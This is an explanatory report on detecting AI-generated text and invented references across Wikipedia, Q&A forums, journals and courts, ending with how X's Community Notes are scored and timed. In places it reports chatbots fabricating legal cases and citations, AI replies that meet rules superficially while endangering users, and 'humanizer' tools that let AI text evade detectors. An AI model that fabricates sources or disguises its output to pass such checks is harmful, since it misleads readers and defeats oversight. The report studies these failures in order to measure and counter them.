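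The emails probably helped, but the drop from 25% to 5% may exaggerate the effect. The 25% was a projection, not a rate measured in a comparison group. Pangram also measured the result, so a student who responded to a warning by disguising the AI text better would have counted as a success.

### How much AI text reaches Wikipedia

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff made the first careful estimate in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024). They ran new pages through one commercial and one open-source detector, set to flag about 1% of pages by mistake, and found AI-generated passages in just over 5% of new articles, as *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) notes. Later estimates are about 20% for late 2025 and 15–16% for early 2026. These rest on a commercial detector, so part of the rise since 2024 could come from better detection. The small fall in 2026 may mean that the new rules deterred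 people, or that more of them disguised their text. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the impact of AI at about 1% in certain categories, but that figure isn't a share of new articles.

In October 2025, the number of edits by accounts that administrators had blocked for AI use was doubling about every 100 days, according to *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away* (Bri, Soni and HaeB, 2025). At that rate, it would grow more than twelvefold in a year. But stricter blocking would produce the same growth as more AI text, so the increase can't be attributed to more AI text alone.

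In *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues collected all 11,882 warning tags for suspected AI text that editors placed on the English Wikipedia between October 2024 and September 2026. Editors placed about 190 tags a month up to November 2025 and about 920 a month after that. Of the 797 people who placed tags, three placed 70% of the total.

Tagging may be becoming less dependent on a few people. The busiest tagger's share fell from 53% in June 2026 to 25% in September, while the number of active taggers rose from 128 to 163. But taggers also explained themselves less. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of stated reasons that mentioned something in the text, such as its vocabulary or structure, fell from about 80% to below 20%. Most reasons now link to an outside page, such as the noticeboard where volunteers discuss AI cases. This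 is efficient when a discussion has already covered everything an editor wrote, but the next volunteer may have to read that discussion to find out which sentence to check.

### AI-generated sources

A careful Wikipedia editor can also introduce AI errors by trusting a bad source. The French technology news site Next knew of about 1,000 French-language news sites with mostly AI-generated content in January 2025, and nearly 20,000 by November 2026 (Truong, 2026, *IA et faux médias*). Many of these sites copy the look of real newspapers and earn money from advertising, and probably nobody checks their articles before publication.

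LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that French Wikipedia contains more than 30,000 references to 2,187 AI-generated news sites. Volunteers can't find these references by looking for signs of AI prose in the encyclopedia, because a person may have written the sentence and the source may support it. They have to check whether the source itself is right, which usually takes much longer than checking what it contains.

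A list of sites makes the references manageable to review, because each of the 2,187 sites has about 14 references on average and one decision about a site can settle many of them. In 2025 Next gave Wikipedia's editors an earlier list of just over 800 AI-generated sites cited on Wikipedia, and the editors who checked it found no false positives. Next and Wikimédia France, a non-profit that supports Wikipedia, now want to give volunteers a tool based on the longer list. As with AI text in articles, the list identifies where a claim came from, not whether it is wrong, so some of the 30,000 references presumably support true sentences that now need a better source.

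### Stack Overflow's dispute

Stack Overflow had the same problem and banned ChatGPT's answers in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. Too many of the answers were wrong, they looked plausible, and people could post them much faster than experienced users could test them. A later experiment in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* supports that reasoning, since participants were better at recognizing ChatGPT's answers than at spotting the errors in them.

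In May 2023, the company that runs Stack Overflow told its volunteer moderators that, in most cases, they could no longer remove answers merely because they suspected AI had written them. It argued that detectors and moderators were wrongly accusing too many people. Many moderators went on strike in June because they expected the new policy to fill the site with bad answers. The strike ended in August with a deal that again let moderators act on agreed signs of AI authorship, and the site's ban on AI-written answers remained in place.

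Moderators seem to have deleted few suspected AI answers after that. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) examined Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Of 3.55 million answers in a September 2023 copy of the data, only 4,663 were gone by April 2024, and 1,867 of those had been posted since ChatGPT's release. On sites with a lot of code, the deleted answers used words typical of language models nearly twice as often as those that stayed, so moderators were probably removing some AI text. But the count misses anything deleted before September 2023, and moderators may well have deleted the most obvious cases within hours.

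Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, mostly among newer users, according to earlier research reviewed in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) found that basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 6.7% over three years. A smaller site for developers using the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum received 8,316 questions in 2022 and 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from about three hours to almost 13, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). A slump in cryptocurrency prices may explain part of the drop in questions.

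The longer waits on the Ethereum site suggest that experts left too or that the remaining questions were harder, since fewer questions should otherwise give experts more time for each one. The lost questions also matter because other programmers on Stack Overflow can vote down a wrong answer and explain the mistake to later readers. No expert sees the same wrong answer when a chatbot gives it in a private conversation.

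Posting didn't fall everywhere after ChatGPT's launch. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared posting in Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer with posting in other communities. It estimated a 5% rise after the launch, and its margin of error ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. Reddit's moderators therefore kept their old workload and also had to deal with AI text.

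### AskHistorians

AskHistorians put the burden of proof on contributors long before ChatGPT. Its moderators remove any answer that isn't detailed and comprehensive, including jokes, bare links and correct one-line replies. Sarah Gilbert, a moderator and researcher, explains why in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). Reddit shows readers the answers with the most votes, and early answers have longer to collect them. A reply that a historian spent hours on would get fewer votes than a quick one, so moderators remove the quick ones.

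Because of AI, long text is no longer a sign of effort, so moderators now have to judge whether a writer is a person as well as whether they know the subject. Sage Ross describes the same problem on Wikipedia, where editors used to trust newcomers whose writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject.

Following a community's rules is now weak evidence of good faith too. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) looked at AI replies in online health communities and found that GPT-4's were the most likely to follow explicit rules, such as protecting people's anonymity. Some replies followed the rules only superficially and could still put people at risk, but a moderator who checked them against the rules would have approved them.

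AskHistorians allows some uses of AI and lets people appeal, but Gilbert admits its moderators have banned real people they mistook for bots. Users also accuse one another. The accused are often experts, and one was a famous historian who had taken part for years. People learning English and people with disabilities also face more accusations. Moderators now delete public accusations, but Gilbert has seen people withdraw after a false one. When an expert withdraws, the forum loses someone who could have caught errors.

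### How well people and detectors recognise AI text

Most people are poor at recognising AI text. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Accuracy was generally close to the 50% expected from guessing, and worst for text. Knowing the subject didn't help much. Experienced surgeons identified who had written manuscripts in their own field 54% of the time, and university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts.

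The review may understate how well the best readers can spot AI text. Only two of its 24 results on text were clearly better than chance, but Ramos based the margins of error on the number of people in each study and ignored how many texts each person judged. As a result, two raters who identified AI-written application essays with 97% and 99% accuracy did not count as clearly better than chance.

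Experience with AI writing seems to matter more for spotting AI text than knowledge of the subject. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI-written. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing misclassified only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been reworded to avoid detection. Wikipedia's most active taggers get similar practice. But the experiment used models from 2024, and a tired volunteer working alone is less reliable than a vote of five.

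The signs people use to spot AI text also depend on what they expect to read. Morgenstern and colleagues surveyed students in Vermont, who often associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing. Wikipedia's editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotional language. Each group noticed text that was out of place in its own setting. An editor who judges text by whether it fits Wikipedia's style will suspect a newcomer who hasn't learned it yet, and will miss AI text that imitates it well.

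The best detectors rarely flag plain prose that people wrote without AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from before AI text was common. It missed about 29% of the AI text in languages other than English. Wiki Education had to stop using Pangram on bibliographies and outlines because their lists and fragments caused false alarms.

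Mixed and disguised texts are much harder to detect. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64–80% of texts with light AI edits, while GPTZero, another detector, flagged 38–49%. When a "humanizer", a tool that disguises AI text, rewrote the AI texts, more than 96% got past both detectors. In a 2025 test, Pangram made almost no errors even on humanized text, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). The two tests may have used different tools, or humanizers may have improved in between.

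These results suggest that a rule allowing light AI editing but forbidding AI writing is hard to enforce with detectors. A detector may flag a paragraph that an honest contributor asked a chatbot to tidy up, which Wikipedia permits, and miss AI text from someone who paid for a humanizer to disguise it. Wiki Education found that the smallest corrections from the writing tool Grammarly never set off Pangram, so the risk of flagging permitted edits depends on how much the AI changes.

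### What the stand-in costs

Even perfect detection of AI text would catch only some of the errors. Suppose that AI writes 150 of every 1,000 new articles and that 100 of those fail verification, in line with the two-thirds rate Wiki Education found. Deleting all 150 would remove 100 faulty articles and 50 acceptable ones. How worthwhile that is depends on how many of the 850 human-written articles also fail verification, and there is no good figure for that. The table shows three possibilities.

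| Human articles that fail | All failing articles | Share removed by deleting all AI text |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 117 | 85% |
| 10% | 185 | 54% |
| 30% | 355 | 28% |

The middle row would still be a good result for volunteers with little time. Its 54% catch rate is about what people achieved in experiments that asked them to find AI errors directly, and judging authorship usually takes far less time than opening every source. But the trade-off gets worse if models become more accurate, because more of the deleted articles will be sound, or if humanizers hide more of the faulty ones.

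People wrongly accused of using AI can seldom prove that they wrote the text themselves, however well they know the subject, which is why such disputes drag on. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience on Wikipedia describes being accused of adding AI text to an article that was mostly the editor's own work, and then failing to get two formal complaints upheld. This account gives one side of an unresolved dispute.

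Showing that a source supports a sentence is much easier. When Wiki Education's students insisted that flagged work was their own, staff allowed it back if the instructor could confirm that it was accurate and find each fact in its cited source. Many instructors who tried this couldn't find the facts. The check took longer than reading a detector's score, but it let honest students clear their work, and it would have caught a bad citation whether a person or an AI had written it.

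## How many invented references get past journals and courts?

Wiki Education found invented references in only 7% of the articles it reviewed, but they are the easiest AI error to count. Anyone with a good catalogue can check whether a cited paper or court case exists without judging the argument. Every invented reference in a published paper got past the authors, reviewers and editors.

Journals seem to let most invented references through. In a study that followed suspect references from draft to publication, about 85% were still in the published version. Courts have caught invented material in more than 2,000 cases, but nobody can calculate what share they miss.

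### Two audits of one archive

For *Fabricated citations*, a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) audited nearly 2.5 million papers dated from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. CIDRAP, a health-news service at the University of Minnesota, describes the method in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Many references carry an identifier, a number that leads to the cited paper's record in a catalogue. The team's software fetched that record and compared it with the reference. If they differed, the software filtered out likely formatting differences and searched for the title in four large catalogues, including Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as an error if its title turned up under another identifier, and as fabricated if the title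 turned up nowhere.

The team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. This rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The rate was 57% higher in review articles, which many doctors rely on for an overview of the research.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used another method to check 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint repositories (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), where researchers post papers before peer review. They looked up every title, whether or not the reference had an identifier, and matched 95.1% at the first attempt. They cut the unmatched share to 1.54% by removing sources that weren't academic papers and re-reading garbled titles, then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

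Some cited titles couldn't be matched even in papers written before ChatGPT, because of formatting problems or gaps in the catalogues. Zhao and colleagues used the pre-ChatGPT share of unmatched titles as a baseline and counted only the rise above it as invented. By August 2025 the rise was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. Projected to the end of the year, the rise amounts to 146,932 invented references across the four repositories in 2025.

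The two audits' estimates of the rate of invented references in PubMed Central differ by a factor of about 27. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. At about 51 references per paper, Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues' rate for the last quarter of 2025 was 51 per 10,000 papers.

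Most of the gap probably comes from references that Topaz and colleagues never checked. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), they examined only references with a PubMed identifier, leaving out 28.5 million of the 125.6 million. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so it could be counted only if an author, a chatbot or a publisher's software had attached another paper's identifier. Most invented references are therefore probably among those left out.

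Topaz and colleagues also designed their filters to avoid flagging real references. About 91% of the references they flagged were fabricated, but they did not measure what share of all invented references their system caught. Their count of 4,046 is therefore more reliable as a minimum than as an estimate of the total.

Zhao and colleagues' method could overcount or undercount invented references. If authors have cited newer or more obscure work since 2022, some real papers missing from the catalogues would count as invented. But the researchers also accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so they would not count an invented reference that authors had copied from one another. They call their total conservative.

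### Checking by hand

Software can also mistake real references for invented ones. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader's question prompted a second check, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) replaced that figure with 0.14%, or 13 invented references out of 9,012. The first audit had extracted references from PDF files, which often garbled the identifiers, and none of the 939 references it had flagged turned out to be invented. It had also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 invented references.

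Zhao and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing recent papers with older ones, since garbled titles should be about as common in papers from 2021 as in papers from 2025. Still, İlter's correction is a good reason to distrust any count that nobody has checked by hand.

In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, an investigation for *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examined a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. They worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking tools. Software ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s journalists manually checked the top 100. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. Another 22 were fine, and 13 remained unclear.

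If that rate of about 1.6% held for the 7 million or so scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invented reference. The real number is probably higher, because the software also assigned some risk to a few hundred more publications that the journalists didn't check.

*Nature*'s rate is about seven times Topaz and colleagues' rate for 2025, but it is also hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' estimate. Affected papers in Topaz and colleagues' audit averaged 1.4 invented references each. At that average, Zhao and colleagues' total would require nearly one in ten PubMed Central papers to contain an invented reference, well above the share in any of the hand-checked audits of published papers. The true rate for PubMed Central probably lies between those of the two audits.

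### Computer-science conferences

Reviewers at AI conferences know better than most people that language models invent references, but they have still missed many. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. Software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one cited title it could not match. The researchers then searched for those titles by hand and confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The share rose with each meeting, reaching 3.7% at EMNLP in late 2025.

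The detection company GPTZero found 100 invented references in papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) reports that an independent analysis had found at least 53 papers with such references. Three to five reviewers had passed each paper. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarises research that found about two-thirds of the 100 references were complete fabrications and all had several details wrong.

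*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found far more. It estimates that about one in 20 papers from NeurIPS 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented, and it found some even in award-winning papers. NeurIPS accepted roughly 5,000 papers that year, so that would be about 250 papers. The figure is higher partly because the paper also counts a real title with a badly wrong list of authors as an invented reference.

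| Papers | Share with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| PubMed Central, 2025 (Topaz and colleagues) | 0.2% |
| Five large publishers, 2025 (Naddaf and Quill) | At least 1.6% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 (Sakai and colleagues) | At least 2.6% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 (GPTZero) | At least 1% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 (Russinovich and colleagues) | About 5% with two or more |

Invented references also appear in smaller fields. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 in 14 papers on computing education. At SIGCSE TS, a conference in that field, the number of invented references rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. The researchers began with 464 suspicious references, but more than nine in ten were false alarms or could not be confirmed as invented.

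### How many does review stop?

Published papers contain only the invented references that got past reviewers and editors. Counting the ones they stopped requires seeing the papers before review, which Zhao and colleagues did at two points.

Zhao and colleagues first looked at 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv, whose moderators screen submissions without reviewing them in full. In August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators evidently turned away some of the worst manuscripts, but the researchers estimate that 78.8% of invented references still got through.

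They then traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published. Of the suspect references, 85.3% were still there.

That figure probably makes journals look worse than they are. Some of the unmatched references must be real works that the catalogues don't list, and reviewers were right to leave those alone. The study also covers only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it misses any paper that journals permanently rejected because of its references.

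The head of Grounded AI told *Nature* that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers stop a large share. The company has a product to sell, but its figure and the 85% could both be right. Editors may reject many manuscripts with invented references, often for other faults, but rarely correct the references in papers they want to publish. Authors can also submit a rejected manuscript to another journal.

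### Why reviewers miss them

Most of these misses probably happen because nobody looked up the reference. Looking one up is quick and needs no special knowledge, unlike finding the planted errors that reviewers missed in earlier studies. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four US cents each. Long before chatbots, roughly one in four references in medical journals contained some error. Topaz and colleagues, quoted by CIDRAP, take this to mean that reviewers don't routinely check references.

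Editors and conference organisers who check for invented references find many. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She compares reference lists using plagiarism software and checks suspicious entries by hand, which she didn't do before 2025. ACL (2026) ran an automated check on papers it had already accepted for its 2026 meeting and had senior organisers confirm the results. It found references to non-existent work in more than 100 papers and rejected them all. Reviewers had caught many other cases earlier, so they could evidently spot invented references at least some of the time.

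Knowledge still helps a person notice an invented reference without a systematic check. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, got an alert that a dental journal had cited him and saw at once that he didn't recognise the title. Few reviewers know a cited work that well. About two-thirds of the affected papers in Sakai and colleagues' audit had only one or two suspicious references, in lists that typically have about 40.

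Authors have the first chance to catch an invented reference, and inexperienced ones seem to miss more. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those on comparable papers. They may know the literature less well, use AI more or check less, and the data can't separate these explanations.

Some invented references would also survive a quick search. Nine of the 13 that İlter found mixed details from real papers with invented details. One cited the well-known paper Self-Refine with made-up authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title, but gave the real paper's arXiv number. A reviewer who looked up that number would have found a genuine paper and might have stopped there. Google Scholar also lists a growing number of works that appear only in other papers' citations, so even a search for the exact title can seem to confirm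 an invented reference.

Missed invented references are weak evidence of how well reviewers catch wrong reasoning, because a reviewer who never opens the reference list may have spent hours on the statistics. The audits also don't measure how often real sources fail to support the text, which was a far more common problem than invented references in Wiki Education's sample. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, said in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that invented references were "low-hanging fruit" and that inaccurate or biased AI citations were the bigger problem.

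### Screening and bans

Publishers and conferences have started to screen reference lists with software. GPTZero checked more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR's 2026 meeting and flagged 9,000 (about 1.3%) for human review. The flagged references came from around 1,000 manuscripts, about 5% of all submissions. ICLR treats invented references as an ethics violation and rejects the paper, but it would not tell *Nature* how many it had rejected. GPTZero announced that EMNLP now screens every reference in every submission, and a single one that organisers can't verify may lead to rejection and a ban for all the authors until after the 2027 meeting.

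Penalties this severe need a human check because the tools for detecting invented references raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had confirmed by hand that 71 were sound and 33 were problematic, a category that covers wrong identifiers and mismatched authors as well as invented references.

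| Tool | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

At RefChecker's false-alarm rate, an honest author with 40 sound references would get about 20 warnings. That rate comes from a small test of three documents, and a tool can do much better with other settings. Russinovich and colleagues, who built RefChecker, used it in their own audit with a stricter definition and a second web search, which brought the share of references it called invented below 1% in most cases. A few false alarms are a minor inconvenience for an author checking a paper before submission, but an editor with thousands of manuscripts would need many more hours to sort them out.

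In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced a one-year ban to deter authors from submitting language-model output they haven't checked. The ban applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check the output, such as invented references or leftover remarks from the chatbot. After the ban, authors can post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted. Dietterich announced this in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page, as Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out.

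Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* gives one reaction in its headline. The claim that the ban is unenforceable is plausible, because Zhao and colleagues estimated 3,353 invented references on arXiv in August 2025. At two per paper, moderators would have to find and confirm nearly 1,700 papers a month. A ban could still deter authors who expect even a small chance of being caught, since they can easily run their own references through a checker.

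### When to retract

When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, 98.4% of the 2,810 biomedical papers with invented references remained uncorrected, Topaz told ThePrint (2026). Publishers had therefore acted on only about 45. The audit may have been the first time anyone noticed the problem in many of these papers, so the figure doesn't show that publishers refused to act.

Editors and researchers disagree about what publishers should do now. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of major medical journals, argued in a commentary on the audit that every paper with an invented reference should be retracted. They reasoned that authors are responsible for the whole paper and that retractions might make others check their references. Dietterich defends arXiv's ban on the grounds that if authors didn't check what the model wrote, readers can't trust anything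 in the paper.

David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on how the paper uses the reference. Removing an invented reference from a background sentence doesn't change a laboratory result, but in a review article the cited studies are the data. Resnik and Hosseini argue that citing an invented reference that directly supports a review's conclusions amounts to fabricating data.

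Topaz takes a similar view. One paper in the audit, on urinary tract surgery, had 18 invented references out of 30, and Topaz would retract a paper like that. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, and many of those were probably honest mistakes. For these papers, Topaz prefers a correction when the references are incidental. The dental journal that miscited Cabanac issued a correction, replacing the invented reference with his real preprint within about two months. The paper's authors said that ChatGPT had corrupted the reference and that their conclusions did not depend on it.

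Publishers' rules vary. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain invented references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis did retract an editorial in an education journal after the journal's editors, who had written it, couldn't explain its fake references.

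Resnik's approach is fairer to authors whose results are sound, but it takes far more work. Someone has to read each paper to judge how it uses the invented reference, whereas retracting every affected paper requires only proof that a cited work doesn't exist. At an hour each, the 110,000 publications in *Nature*'s estimate would take 110,000 hours.

### Courts

In a lawsuit, somebody usually has a reason to check the references, whereas a journal reviewer gains nothing by looking one up. A lawyer who shows that the other side cited a non-existent case can weaken its argument and damage its credibility, and may recover some costs. Lawyers also have to read the cases an opponent relies on in order to answer them, so they often discover invented ones during ordinary work.

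The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that don't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion.

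Linda Kevins, a New York judge quoted in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), warned that such errors waste the time and money of both the opponent and the court. This kind of checking works less well if the opponent has no lawyer, doesn't contest the filing or can't afford to look up every case. Then only the judge and the court's staff are likely to check the filing.

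Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually false citations. It had 979 cases on 1 March 2026 and 1,455 on 17 May. By 10 October it had 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal-data company that analysed the list. Of the 1,492 US cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

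Penalties have not stopped the number of cases from growing. Vaquill counted four US cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. AI use among lawyers has grown too, so the number might have risen even faster without the fines. But penalties are typically modest, with a median of $3,000 where a sum was recorded, although one Oregon case reached $110,204. Only about a fifth of the lawyers' cases led to a professional sanction.

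Judges have been harsher on lawyers who hide the problem. In two federal appeals in 2026, the courts wrote that the lawyers would probably or possibly have received lighter penalties if they had been open about what happened. In one, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. This gives lawyers a stronger reason to correct an invented case quickly once someone finds it than to check for one before filing.

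Some courts are trying to make lawyers check their citations before filing. One US state now requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The same article cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading AI legal research products, so buying a specialist tool isn't enough to meet that standard. People without lawyers often have only cheaper general models, whose hallucination rates on legal questions are probably not improving, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*.

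Charlotin's list can't show how well courts catch invented cases, because

miss rate = missed ÷ (missed + caught)

and the list contains only cases that somebody caught. If courts and opponents missed another 2,184, the miss rate would be 50%. If they missed 20,000, it would be about 90%. The list would look exactly the same. It also leaves out invented cases that an opponent noticed but that never led to a written decision, for example because the parties settled.

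For the same reason, the list's growth doesn't show whether detection is getting better or worse. The number of recorded cases would rise if lawyers filed more invented citations, opponents checked more citations, judges wrote about invented ones more often, or more people reported them to Charlotin. To estimate the miss rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of filings, including uncontested ones, and look up every case they cite, much as *Nature*'s journalists did with papers.

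## Do corrections reach the people who saw the error in time?

Corrections usually reach only some of the people who saw the error. On X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write corrections that appear underneath misleading posts. In the most detailed study of these corrections, a post had already received about 60% of its views by the time the correction appeared. Scientific journals take years to retract a paper, and most authors who cite it afterwards don't mention the retraction.

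Neither channel deals only with AI errors, and most of the evidence concerns falsehoods that people wrote. But an AI-written falsehood spreads the same way once someone posts or publishes it.

### How much of the audience is left

A correction attached to a post can only reach people who see the post afterwards. If the rate of new views keeps halving at regular intervals, then

share of views still to come = (1/2)^(delay ÷ half-life)

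where the half-life is the time it takes a post to get half of all the views it will ever get. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, estimated a median half-life of about 80 minutes. After 24 hours, about 95% of posts were getting practically no new views. The table also shows two longer half-lives, because popular posts can keep spreading for much longer.

| Half of all views come within | Still to come after 5 hours | After 15 hours | After 48 hours |
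|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | 7% | Under 0.1% | Practically none |
| 4 hours | 42% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| 10 hours | 71% | 35% | 4% |

Real posts don't fade this smoothly, since a famous person can revive an old one by sharing it. Still, a correction after 15 hours comes too late for a typical post and can reach about a third of a long-lived post's audience.

Most people who saw a post before it was corrected will never see the correction. In 2023, X began notifying users when a post they had liked, shared or replied to was corrected. But the corrected posts in the study mentioned above averaged 2.73 million views and only about 18,000 likes, reposts and replies combined, or fewer than one for every 100 views.

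### How Community Notes works

X calls these corrections Community Notes. Ordinary users can join the programme, but they have to rate other people's notes for a while before they can write their own. A note is a short text, usually with a link to a source, and at first only other contributors can see it. They rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

X doesn't simply count the votes, because a large group with one political view could then publish whatever it liked. Its software explains each rating as a sum:

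predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates viewpoints from past ratings, and in practice they correspond closely to left and right. If right-wing raters praise a note and left-wing raters reject it, the software attributes the split to viewpoint and the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score rises if both sides praise the note, because viewpoint can't account for their agreement. X publishes a note when its score reaches 0.40, as long as the note's viewpoint is not too far to either side and the note passes a few other tests.

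The number of ratings matters too. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the software in effect starts every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness:

helpfulness score = average rating above expectation × ratings ÷ (ratings + 9)

A note whose ratings average 0.8 above what the software would otherwise predict reaches the 0.40 score needed for publication after 9 ratings. At 0.6 above, it needs 18 ratings, and at 0.5 it needs 36. The need for many ratings stops a few friends from publishing a bad note quickly, but it also delays good notes on posts that few contributors see.

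After a note passes, X holds it for 30 to 60 minutes and then shows it to everyone who sees the post. Later ratings can still remove the note until its status locks, two weeks after it was written.

### How many notes appear, and when

Between November 2025 and August 2026, contributors wrote 857,256 notes and X published 91,670 of them, or 10.7%. Many of the others still needed ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met the main scoring system's other requirements and found that a third would pass if they got more ratings like the ones they already had. Most would probably never get them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

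These notes form a backlog like those at journals, but the shortage is of volunteers' ratings. Laprevotte tested a rule that would publish a note once its ratings were stronger than those of at least five notes X had already published. On past data, adding this rule to X's own system would have published 39% more notes. When both methods published the same note, the new rule typically did so only 54 minutes sooner. Raters whom X had chosen at random found the extra notes somewhat less helpful. They rated them positively 86% of the time, compared with 91% for the notes X published.

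Estimates of the delay differ partly because they measure from different starting points. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, reports that notes that get a verdict typically get it about six hours after they are written, which leaves out the time before the note existed. ISD (2025), a non-profit that studies online disinformation, measured from the post and found a median delay of more than 15 hours. Laprevotte cites a study that put the average at 26 hours.

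Fortune (2025) reports a much longer average of 14 days, from a study by the research group DDIA. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures, even if a few very late notes raised the average a lot. Purnell's average wait for a verdict was less than a day.

Notes do worst in a crisis, when many false claims appear at once. In ISD's sample of popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% received a visible note, which took 46 hours on average to appear. Professional fact-checkers can be slower. Laprevotte cites research finding that, during the 2022 US midterm elections, their typical article appeared four days after a false story first surfaced.

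### What a note does to a post

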